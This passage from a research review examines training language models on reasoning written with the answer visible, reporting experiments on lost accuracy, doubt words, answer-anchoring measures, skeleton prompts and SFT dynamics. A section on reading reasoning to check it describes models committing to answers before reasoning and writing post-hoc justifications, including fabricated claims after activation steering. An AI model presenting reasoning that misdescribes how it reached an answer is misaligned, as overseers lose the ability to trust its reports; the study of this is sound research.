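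To test whether the early answers cause the loss of accuracy, the researchers split the hinted solutions into those that state the answer early and the rest, and trained a student on each group. Because the two groups contain different problems, they also trained students on the blind solutions to each group's problems.

| Problems | Trained on hinted solutions | Trained on blind solutions |
|---|---|---|
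| 438 whose hinted solution states the answer early | 64.2% | 94.0% |
| 497 whose hinted solution does not | 86.2% | 94.8% |

The early group did 22.0 points worse than the late group when the solutions were hinted, but only 0.8 points worse when they were blind. The choice of problems cannot explain the 21.2-point difference between these gaps. This difference averaged 16.9 points over three runs.

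Lee and colleagues then took the 438 early-answer solutions, deleted the line in each that first states the answer, and trained again. The cut removed about 1.4% of a typical solution. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, closing 83% of the gap with training on the blind solutions.

This fits Ortega and colleagues' account of self-delusion, since a student that has to guess the early answer continues as if an informed writer had supplied it. The hinted student's errors are consistent with this, because it stated its final answer early in 74.2% of its wrong solutions but only 44.7% of its correct ones. This is weak evidence on its own, since there were only 62 wrong solutions and the student may guess more on hard problems anyway. The early answer is also not the only source of harm, since training on late-answer solutions lowered accuracy by 8.6 points compared with training on blind solutions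 to the same problems.

### Wrong answers and unfinished ones

The lost accuracy comes partly from faulty derivations and partly from solutions that never end. On the MATH-500 problems where both students gave an answer, the student trained on hinted solutions was 9.5 points less accurate than the blind-trained student. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the hinted student gave no usable answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the blind-trained student. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, the accuracy gap on finished problems was 21.1 points, and the hinted student left 12.6% of problems unfinished, compared with 1.8% for the blind-trained student.

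The hinted student trained on shorter texts than the blind-trained student, with a median of 18,200 characters against 24,700, yet it wrote about 29% more on the test. Lee and colleagues explain that it never learned to derive an unknown answer, so it keeps generating without settling on one. The early-answer solutions also seem to cause most of this. A student trained on them alone failed to finish 15.4% of problems, compared with 1.6% for one trained on the late-answer solutions.

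The loss in accuracy was greatest when the students were limited to about 8,000 tokens. It shrank as the limit increased but never disappeared.

### Predicting the loss in other models

A developer can measure the answer-first rate without any training, by having a model write some solutions with the answer in view and some without, and comparing the two rates. Lee and colleagues did this for eight reasoning models, then trained each model on its own solutions of both kinds.

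| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | MATH-500 before training | After blind solutions | After hinted solutions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 64.8% | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 59.8% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4% | 92.2% | 74.6% | 17.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4% | 94.8% | 82.6% | 12.2 |
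| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6% | 89.7% | 82.4% | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2% | 92.2% | 83.4% | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8% | 65.8% | 64.6% | 1.2 |

Each extra point in the answer-first rate goes with roughly one extra point of lost accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96. For four of the models, the researchers predicted the loss before they evaluated the trained students. They predicted losses of 24.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 17.4 for Llama-Nemotron-8B, 10.1 for GLM-Z1-9B and 7.5 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. All four predictions were close but slightly too low.

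The relation rests on only eight models, and for six of them the researchers did only one training run on each kind of solution. The model with the smallest loss lost 12 points even from its own blind solutions, so its result is weak evidence about hints. Lee and colleagues left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its students fell below 5% accuracy and produced endless loops. It had by far the largest rise in answer-first rate, so the relation may not hold for models with such a large rise.

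Accuracy also falls when the writer and the student are different models. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 points when Llama-Nemotron-8B wrote the solutions and 10.2 when GLM-Z1-9B did. With Qwen3-8B as the writer and Qwen3-1.7B as the student, the average loss was 6.9 points, but losses in the three runs varied widely (16.8, 4.0 and −0.2). In programming, where the writer saw a reference program and the filter ran tests, the share of MBPP+ benchmark problems solved fell from 68.3% to 58.8%.

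### Seeing the answer and being told to justify it

The hinted prompt in the main experiment contains both the answer and an instruction to reach it. Lee and colleagues separated the two by leaving the answer in view and changing the instruction. In one version, the instruction was to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end. Two others, which they called "final-check" and "out-of-band", used neutral instructions with no request for a justification.

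| How the training solutions were made | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Answer shown, writer told to reach it | 78.9% |
| The same, with early-answer solutions dropped | 85.1% |
| Answer shown, writer told to derive first | 90.7% |
| Answer shown, final-check instruction | 93.7% |
| Answer shown, out-of-band instruction | 94.3% |
| Answer not shown | 95.1% |

Most of the harm therefore comes from the request to justify a known answer. Showing the answer without that request lowered accuracy by only 1.3 or 0.7 points. The true loss may be a little higher, because the students in the two neutral conditions trained with a different memory-saving method. A blind-trained student that used the same method scored 96.2% in a single run, which would make the loss about two points.

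The derive-first instruction recovered 11.8 of the 16.2 lost points and kept every problem. Dropping the early-answer solutions recovered about 6 points and discarded nearly half the data. Writing the solutions without seeing the answer gave the best result and required no extra resources. However, Qwen3-8B could solve all of these problems without the answer in two attempts, and developers want hints for problems that are harder than that.

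### Multiple-choice questions

Lee and colleagues found no clear loss on two multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, which covers general knowledge, the blind-trained student scored 54.8% and the hinted one 54.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the hinted student scored 40.2% and the blind-trained one 37.6%, a difference within the noise. Lee and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear loss to the format, because choosing an option requires little derivation. But these were the same students as before, trained on mathematics, so the results don't show how training on hinted solutions to multiple-choice questions would affect accuracy.

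Some evidence suggests the harm may be smaller there. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), models explained whether an image was persuasive, with and without seeing the correct label. When a model also got the label right unaided, its two explanations were very similar in meaning, scoring about 92% on two measures. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) reports that showing the label was crucial for good explanations in tasks such as judging sentiment, because without it the writer sometimes argued for a wrong label. But this finding is about the quality of the explanations, and filtering for correct answers would also have removed those that ended in a wrong label.

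Goncharov and colleagues trained three student models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on a much larger teacher's reasoning about MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question. The students did worse when the teacher explained a given answer for every question than when they trained on its ordinary attempts. When the teacher used the answer only to correct its failed attempts, the students' average accuracy was 52.49%, compared with 51.61% for ordinary attempts.

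This gain is less certain than the decline. It appeared in two of the three students, each trained once, and only with a reasoning limit of 4,096 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, training on the corrected attempts gave a score of 52.65%, compared with 52.78% for the ordinary ones. The ordinary set also included attempts that ended in a wrong answer, so some of the benefit may come from replacing wrong answers rather than from the correction itself.

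Even so, the contrast between the two uses of the answer is consistent with the prompt experiment. A teacher that explains a known answer is justifying a conclusion from the first word. In a corrected attempt, everything before the correction was written without seeing the answer, and attempts that were already right contain no hint.

The same researchers found a larger benefit from giving the student answers without any reasoning. In this method, which they call answer mixing, they added 256 examples whose whole target was the correct letter to 1,024 reasoning texts in each round of training. Average accuracy rose to 55.08% when the questions for these examples were chosen at random, and to 57.15% when they were chosen by "entropy gain". This measure, recalculated every round, favours questions on which the student is less certain of the letter than two models of about 70 billion parameters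 are. A bare letter gives the student no false derivation to imitate, but the researchers do not know why the bare answers help. Better formatting explains little of the gain, because few of the students' answers were invalid.

### Hints for the problems a model fails

Lee and colleagues also tested hints the way STaR uses them. They trained one student on blind solutions alone and another on the same solutions plus hinted ones for the problems the blind attempts had failed. For Qwen3-8B, hinted solutions made up 45.8% of the larger set, and accuracy was 91.2% with them and 95.2% without. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they made up 27.6%, and accuracy was 90.7% with them and 92.2% without.

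If accuracy loss were proportional to the share of hinted solutions, the two models would have lost about 7.4 and 2.0 points, based on the matched experiments. They actually lost 4.0 and 1.5 points, perhaps because they also learned something new from the extra problems. Both would still have done better without those problems.

Zelikman and colleagues had found the opposite for GPT-J, which gained 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA from rationalisation. GPT-J was a far weaker model that solved only 3.1% of GSM8K problems when prompted with worked examples, so it had little reasoning skill for bad training text to damage. Rationalisation helped most visibly on addition problems, where the model wrote out each column and carry. Faulty working there usually led to a wrong sum even with the hint, so the correctness filter could catch much of the bad reasoning.

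The filter is less reliable with larger models and harder problems. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) trained PaLM 2 models on solutions the models had generated. It left out rationalisation, which in preliminary experiments had substantially increased the number of solutions with a right answer but wrong reasoning.

Much of the disagreement comes from the experiments' different baselines. In *Stepwise-Querying*, Yu, Wang and Wang (2026) trained two students on material from two teachers and tested them on four benchmarks. In all 16 combinations, training on explanations of a finished answer raised the student's accuracy, but by less than training on the teacher's ordinary reasoning did. With one teacher, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.9% on MATH-500 before training, 72.1% after training on explanations, and 75.3% after training on ordinary reasoning. The results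 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in the table of eight models follow the same order. A developer who compares hinted training only with no training will see an improvement in such students and may miss that ordinary reasoning improves them more.

One result does not fit this explanation, because its baseline is blind sampling with the same number of attempts. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-32B to write solutions to 919 AIME problems for training smaller student models. Their training set combined 5,777 blind solutions, 1,108 hinted ones and 2,544 repairs of failed attempts. To make a repair, they found the step in the first third of the attempt where the writer's uncertainty rose most sharply, cut the text just before it, and had the writer continue with the answer in view.

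They then filtered out likely shortcuts. For each step, they divided how surprising the step was by how uncertain the writer still was about the correct answer after it. A high ratio marks a step that is hard to predict from the earlier ones but leaves little doubt about the answer. They dropped the 20% of solutions with the highest peak ratios. In samples of 30 repairs, another language model found invalid or shortcut reasoning in 8 before filtering and 3 afterwards.

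Training introduced the blind solutions first, then the hinted ones, then the repairs. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 58.9% over five benchmarks, compared with 51.1% for blind sampling with equal compute. On AIME 2024 it scored 54.0%, compared with 34.2% for blind sampling. Removing the filter lowered the AIME score to 42.1%, so the quality of the hinted text mattered a lot.

The filter cannot fully explain why hints helped here and hurt in the rescue test of Lee and colleagues. Without it, the student still averaged 54.2%, 3 points above blind sampling. Other differences between the two experiments could also matter. In *HEAL* the writer was stronger than the student, the student averaged only 40.6% before training, and many of the hinted texts began with blind reasoning. The added problems were also of the same kind as the hardest test problems, so leaving them out would have lowered accuracy more.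 No experiment has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

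## How a visible answer changes the reasoning that gets imitated

Besides bringing the answer forward, guidance changes how long a writer searches for a solution and how often it doubts a step.

### Fewer expressions of doubt

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, four different amounts of help on 100 mathematics problems. The model could solve each problem in one to four of eight unaided attempts. The researchers counted how often the model used ten words that signal doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check".

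| What the writer saw | Correct | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A short final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A version the model had rewritten with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

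With the full solution in view, the texts were a seventh as long as those written without help and contained 5% as many doubt words. The short write-up raised accuracy from 30% to 78%, but the writer's reasoning stayed almost as long and hesitant as without help. A worked path therefore seems to remove more of the doubt than the answer does. A hesitant text may also still come from a writer who had help.

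The doubt words mostly mark real uncertainty. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It averaged 0.385 in the unguided texts and 1.34 at the doubt words. The average fell to 0.218 when the model could see the full solution.

One of the problems asks for the number of ways to place 8 rooks on a 9 × 9 chessboard so that none attacks another and all stand on the same colour. The key is that the squares of one colour form two separate smaller boards, one made of odd rows and odd columns and the other of even rows and even columns. The unguided solution starts with a standard counting formula, notes that it could get complicated, and suggests that the squares might split in two. It then questions this idea before confirming it by checking the rows and columns. The published excerpt of the guided solution presents the split as a fact, with no search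 for it. Both solutions reach the correct answer, 40,320.

Kim and colleagues also told the guided writer to solve the problem from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible. The number of doubt words rose from 8.8 to 31.4, still far below 182.5.

They then fine-tuned the same model on 800 of its correct solutions, either unguided or written with the full solution in view.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
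|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.79% | 37.92% | 89.06% | 92.19% |
| After unguided solutions | 51.04% | 40.00% | 87.66% | 90.93% |
| After guided solutions | 20.21% | 12.71% | 57.03% | 65.52% |

On MATH-500, the student trained on guided solutions scored 25.4 points lower than the one trained on unguided solutions. When Lee and colleagues trained the same model on solutions whose writer had seen only the final answer, the difference was 7.3 points. This fits the idea that richer guidance harms training more, although the two experiments differed in other ways.

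The result is hard to interpret mainly because the two sets of solutions differed so much in length. The unguided solutions averaged about 12,000 tokens and the guided ones about 2,000, so the student trained on guided solutions was trained on a sixth as much text and learned to write briefly. Lee and colleagues controlled for length, but their hinted solutions were only about a quarter shorter than the blind ones, so their control does not cover a sixfold difference.

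In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained the model without a guided teacher. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but penalised every use of the ten doubt words, even in correct solutions. Accuracy was lower than without the penalty, but it fell less than when a guided teacher trained the model. Discouraging these words is therefore harmful even without a guided teacher, but the experiment does not show exactly why. The solutions also became shorter, and a model that avoids writing "check" or "alternatively" may also check less and try fewer alternatives.

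### Three measures of dependence on the answer

Doubt words are an indirect sign of guidance. Peng and colleagues measure more directly how much a piece of reasoning $R = (r_1, \dots, r_T)$ depends on the answer $A$ that its writer saw along with the question $Q$.

*Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's content words that reappear in the reasoning. It ignores words that are already in the question and gives rare words more weight:

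$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_{w} \mathrm{idf}(w)\,\min(\mathrm{tf}_R(w), \mathrm{tf}_A(w))}{\sum_{w} \mathrm{idf}(w)\,\mathrm{tf}_A(w)}.$$

Here $w$ runs over the remaining content words of the answer, $\mathrm{tf}_X(w)$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in text $X$, and $\mathrm{idf}(w)$ is larger for rarer words.

*Trajectory anchoring* is the average amount by which seeing the answer reduces a model's uncertainty about the next token:

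$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, r_{<t})\big) - H\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, A, r_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $H$ is entropy. In practice, Peng and colleagues estimate it from five points in each text. If a model hesitates equally between four words without the answer and is certain with it, that point contributes $\ln 4$, or about 1.4 nats.

This quantity is closely related to the floor in the training loss. If the model's blind predictions were the exact average of its guided ones, the expected fall in entropy would equal the mutual information between the next token and the guidance. As with the floor, a high score alone does not mean that a text will damage a student.

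*Probabilistic anchoring* measures how much the reasoning helps a model predict the answer. With $\ell(A \mid C)$ as the average log-probability per token of the answer in context $C$, it is

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{prob}} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\ell(A \mid Q, R) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\ell(A \mid Q)}\right).$$

The score is 0 if the reasoning doesn't help and 1 if it makes the answer certain. Sound reasoning also makes its conclusion easier to predict, so some probabilistic anchoring is normal.

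A text can score low on one measure and high on another. Suppose someone asks what to cook for a guest who avoids gluten, and the answer is "Mushroom risotto, because rice has no gluten." The content words that count are "mushroom", "risotto" and "rice".

- The text "[blank] [blank], because [blank] has no [blank]" contains none of these words, so its lexical anchoring is 0. But a model that sees the answer can predict this text almost token by token, and a model without it cannot, so trajectory anchoring is high.
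- The text "The dish needs a grain other than wheat. Rice, risotto, mushroom" contains all three words, so its lexical anchoring is 1, and it makes the answer easy to predict. Trajectory anchoring is lower, because the first sentence needs no knowledge of the answer and the words that follow are in arbitrary order.

Peng and colleagues built artificial texts of both kinds from real questions and answers to test their measures. They report scores on a scale from 0 to 100, on which 50 is typical of text written with the answer in view. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

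| Text | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written without the answer | 15.4 | 0 | 0 |
| The answer with most content words masked | 6.8 | 100 | 34.5 |
| Blind reasoning followed by scrambled terms from the answer | 93.8 | 69.8 | 100 |
| The answer itself | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The masked answer shows that reasoning can depend strongly on the answer even when word overlap is low. The difference between the measures is less clear for the scrambled terms, because that text still has a fairly high trajectory score.

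### Telling the writer to hide the answer

A simple remedy is to tell the writer not to reveal the answer. Peng and colleagues tested this on open-ended user queries, with Qwen3-4B-Thinking as the writer. They used a plain prompt to request a solution and then an explanation. Their suppression prompt adds an order, repeated three times, not to state or hint at the solution in the explanation. A stronger version includes a threat of punishment by "the Almighty Ruler".

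| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger suppression | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first (described below) | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Suppression slightly reduced word overlap but raised trajectory anchoring by about 11%. Peng and colleagues suggest that Daniel Wegner's psychological theory of ironic processes could explain this. People who try not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to watch for the thought. A model that must avoid an answer may likewise have to keep track of it at every step.

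They have not tested this hypothesis, which predicts, for example, that the model attends more to the answer while writing under suppression. A simpler possible explanation is that text that keeps alluding to an unnamed answer is hard to predict without seeing that answer, which would raise the score even if the model monitored nothing.

The increase is also uncertain. With Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 under suppression and to 50.4 under the stronger version. An earlier measure, based on how uncertainty varies within a text, had also seemed to rise, but most of that rise disappeared after comparison with blind reasoning. Peng and colleagues abandoned the measure, partly because it depended on length. There is therefore stronger evidence that suppression fails to remove dependence on the answer than that it increases it.

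Training student models on suppressed reasoning for Peng and colleagues' 100,000 queries had mixed results. Compared with the plain prompt, the stronger form of suppression raised Qwen3-8B's score from 50.8 to 52.8 on ArenaHard, which tests open-ended requests, but lowered its score from 38.2 to 33.0 on MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations. All four student models did worse on MultiChallenge with either form of suppression.

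Lee and colleagues had more success in mathematics with their derive-first instruction, which asks for a derivation. The suppression prompt instead has the writer state its solution and then explain the solution without mentioning it.

### Writing a skeleton first

Peng and colleagues' alternative gives the writer a plan to follow instead of a ban. It has two steps:

1. The writer sees the question and the answer and drafts a skeleton of about 6 to 12 lines. Each line has one of eight labels, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and a short description of an operation without its result. For example, a line may read "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5".
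2. With the answer still in view, the writer composes one paragraph of reasoning for each line.

Models often broke the format, so the researchers also trained one to follow it. One model wrote ordinary reasoning for known answers, and another turned that reasoning into labelled skeletons. The researchers then fine-tuned a 235-billion-parameter model on the results and used it to write the student models' training texts.

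For the counting problem, a skeleton could list the steps of finding the multiples of each number, checking for double-counting, and correcting for it, without including the 33 or the 8. But in the second step the writer could still get the 8 by subtracting 33 from 41, so the skeleton encourages a derivation but doesn't guarantee one.

The theory behind the method has the same limit. For a skeleton $S$ of $n$ lines, Peng and colleagues prove that

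$$I(A; S \mid Q, n) \;\le\; n\log_2 8 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is a bound on what the description in line $i$ reveals about the answer. The eight labels can carry 3 bits per line, or 30 bits in ten lines. That is little compared with a page of text, but a whole number from 1 to 100 needs fewer than 7 bits. The bound therefore gives no protection for short mathematical answers, and it does not cover the second step at all. In a further test, the researchers swapped the visible answer for another one and generated the reasoning again. On a measure of changed content words, the change was 0.856 with the skeleton and 0.903 with the plain prompt, so the answer still had a strong influence.

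Even so, the method lowered all three anchoring scores and produced better students. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Training text | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hinted reasoning | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Suppression | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Skeleton, by prompt | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, by trained writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

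Finishing the skeleton before starting the reasoning mattered most. When the trained writer alternated between skeleton lines and reasoning, the student's ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2, close to the result for plain hinted reasoning.

Peng and colleagues also compared the method with reasoning that a teacher wrote without seeing an answer. In the best-of-three condition, the teacher wrote three blind attempts and chose the best one itself. The researchers used 16,000 queries and repeated the comparison with a second teacher.

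| Training text | ArenaHard, Qwen3-Max-Preview as teacher | ArenaHard, Kimi 2.5 as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hinted reasoning | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| One blind attempt | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| Best of three blind attempts | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| Skeleton, by prompt | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| Skeleton, by trained writer | 55.1 | 44.0 |

With both teachers, plain hinted reasoning was worse than a single blind attempt. The skeleton prompt beat best-of-three sampling by only 1.5 and 0.4 points. The large gains came from the trained writer, which had training that the blind teachers did not get.

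The AIME results are harder to interpret. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on AIME 2025 and 58.1% on GPQA-Diamond, and training on any kind of hinted text lowered both scores. Peng and colleagues cite the fall on AIME as evidence that justifications teach harmful habits, but they also note that their training queries, which came from a public chatbot-comparison site, lacked competition-level mathematics. They did not report an AIME score for a student trained on blind reasoning about the same queries, so the experiment cannot separate the two possible causes. Comparing the hinted methods with each other is fairer, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and the skeleton prompt's advantage over the plain prompt amounts to two of them.

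### Reading a model's reasoning to check it

People also read a model's reasoning to find out how it reached an answer. Training on justifications makes this less reliable. In the counting problem, a student might guess that 8 numbers were counted twice and then write that these are the multiples of both 4 and 6. Every sentence would be true and the text would look like a derivation, although the answer came from a guess.

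Experiments show that models can settle on an answer before they write any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models on four kinds of yes-or-no question, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. On most tasks, a probe applied just before the reasoning began predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5.

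Cox and colleagues then shifted the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. This often changed the answer, and sometimes the reasoning changed to support the new one. In one case, a model that had answered correctly wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. They also applied the shift while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may have come from that step and not from changing an earlier decision.

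Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (*Therefore I am. I Think*, 2026) found similar behaviour in reasoning models that decide whether to call a tool. The researchers could sometimes read the decision from a model's activations before it produced the first token of reasoning. Changing the activations reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

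Models are less likely to commit to an answer early when a task requires them to work it out. Cox and colleagues' probes were much weaker on logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most. The probes were also weaker on most tasks for the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, and shifting its activations rarely changed its answers. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy recall questions, the answer could be read from the activations long before the text revealed it. On difficult science questions, the answer emerged in the activations and the text at closer to the same time.

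When a model commits to an answer also varies. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models often settle on an answer in a single step partway through their reasoning, and that further reasoning leaves the answer's probability unchanged. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that choose between acting and abstaining, probes did no better than a prediction from the text alone for the first three quarters of the reasoning, but their AUC jumped to 0.976 at the end.

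None of these experiments involved training a model on hinted reasoning, so they do not show that such training causes early commitment. The closest evidence is Lee and colleagues' finding that student models trained on hinted solutions state their own answers earlier. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) suggests that training matters, because models distilled from a stronger reasoner's texts often changed their answer after reasoning, while instruction-tuned models more often justified an answer they already had.

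Genuine expressions of doubt can help a reader. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large change in the model's expected answer. But some recipes for hinted data tell the writer to add hesitation and self-correction. A student that imitates such text may learn to express doubt that doesn't reflect any uncertainty, and a reader could no longer treat backtracking as a sign that the model's expected answer had changed.

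A more direct check is to remove the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. This test can show that the model did not need the reasoning, but when the model did need it, the test cannot show that the reasoning is accurate. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* notes that reasoning can influence an answer and still misdescribe how the model reached it.

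## Why imitation does not single out plausible errors

Even a full solution written without help shows a student only what to write, not which other steps would have been mistakes, and SFT has no other source for that information. How much this matters depends on how SFT changes the probability of the student's likely mistakes as it raises the probability of the training text.

### What training does at a single token

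At each point in a text, a language model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a score $z_v$, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $p_v = e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. If the training text continues with token $y_t$, the loss at that point is $-\log p_{y_t}$, and a training step pushes each logit by an amount proportional to

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_v & \text{if } v = y_t \\ -p_v & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

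Imitation raises the logit of the shown token and lowers the logit of each alternative in proportion to that alternative's probability. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives the same pattern for training that reinforces a model's own correct samples. The gradient there has an extra factor $p_{y_t}$ because the loss uses the token's probability rather than its logarithm.

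Suppose a student working on the counting problem has described the double-counted numbers as "the multiples of", and the training text continues with "12". The table shows one step of size 1, treating each number as a single token.

| Next token | Probability before | Push on the logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.66 |
| "24", a mistake | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.13 |
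| "both", as in "both 4 and 6" | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| All other tokens together | 0.10 | −0.10 in total | 0.08 |

Imitation lowers a token's probability by an amount that depends only on how likely the student considered that token, so a mistake and a harmless rewording that were equally likely fall by the same amount. Zhu, Xia and colleagues likewise note that reinforcing a correct sample lowers the probability of other tokens that could also have led to a right answer.

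Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) argue in *ORPO* that SFT's loss gives "no direct penalty" to tokens outside the training text. That is true of the formula, but during training the softmax lowers the logits of all those tokens. SFT therefore does lower the alternatives at the positions the training text visits, but it does not identify which alternative is a tempting mistake, and guided text rarely visits the positions where the student goes wrong.

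The hinted solution to the counting problem, for example, gets its 8 by subtracting 33 from 41. It never reaches the point where the student must choose between 12 and 24, so training on it doesn't directly teach that choice. A flawless blind solution includes the choice but not the steps after a wrong one, where the student would have to notice that 12 is divisible by both numbers. A solution that makes the mistake and then corrects it includes both, but plain SFT on it also makes the mistake more likely.

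None of this would matter if the student had unlimited blind correct solutions to learn from and could match them exactly, because it would then give wrong solutions zero probability. Real training falls far short of that, and the student then has to solve new problems.

Training also affects places that the text never visits, because the same weights produce the logits everywhere. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse too many harmless requests, gives a formula for this. After a training step on token $y$ in context $x$, the log-probabilities in another context $x'$ change by roughly

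$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $G$ contains the pushes above with their signs reversed. $K$ measures how strongly a change made for $x$ carries over to $x'$, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. If a wrong solution resembles the training text, $K$ is large, and the wording they share becomes more likely in both. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this framework to explain why a model's confidence in a response can change direction during SFT, and to suggest why hallucinations often get worse afterward.

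### Two solutions that share a beginning

Suppose a right and a wrong solution share their first ten tokens and then part at a fork, where one continues with 12 and the other with 24. Before training, the student gives each shared token a probability of 0.5 and each branch of the fork 0.5. Training on correct solutions raises every shared token to 0.8 and moves the fork to 0.6 for the right branch and 0.4 for the wrong one. Ignoring everything after the fork, the probabilities are:

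| | Before | After | Times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten shared tokens | 0.00098 | 0.107 | 110 |
| Right solution | 0.00049 | 0.064 | 132 |
| Wrong solution | 0.00049 | 0.043 | 88 |

The wrong solution has become 88 times more likely, even though it never appeared in training. The odds between the two solutions have moved only from 1:1 to 1.5:1. About 96% of the drop in loss comes from the ten shared tokens, so a training curve would mostly show the student learning what the two solutions have in common.

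The increase in the wrong solution's probability is not harmful in itself. The added probability came from other texts, and if most of those were wrong too, accuracy has improved. But when the student reaches the fork, it still takes the wrong branch 40% of the time.

These numbers are invented, but there is a reason to expect a fork to move less than the wording around it. Phrases like "adding them double-counts" recur in many solutions, so the training updates on them add up. The right token at the fork, however, varies by problem. For example, if the question asked about numbers divisible by 3 or by 8, the double-counted numbers would be the multiples of 24. The updates at the fork therefore partly cancel unless the student learns the rule that distinguishes the two cases.

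Real samples show a similar pattern. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) compares the tokens of right and wrong solutions in reinforcement learning. Their entropy distributions are similar where the model is confident and differ sharply where it is uncertain. Penalising wrong solutions also worked better at uncertain tokens than at confident ones, where the penalty can fall on wording that did not cause the error.

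### Rejected answers become likelier too

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, measured how SFT changes the probability of wrong solutions. They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems and paired correct solutions with wrong ones. When they fine-tuned the model on only the correct solutions, the log-probability of the wrong ones also rose and stayed close to that of the correct ones.

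Accuracy on the test problems still rose, from 55.6% to 65.2%. Doubling the amount of the same kind of data raised it to 66.9%, while using the original amount with a loss that also included the wrong solutions raised it to 73.1%. Pang and colleagues suggest that SFT lags because it lets the probability of the wrong solutions rise. The figures fit this explanation but do not prove it, since the two losses also differ in other ways.

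They also trained the model on the dataset's human-written solutions. Accuracy reached 63.5%, but the probability of the model's own correct solutions barely rose, and the gap between correct and wrong solutions grew only slightly. Training on text in another writer's style can therefore improve a model while doing little to separate its own correct solutions from its wrong ones.

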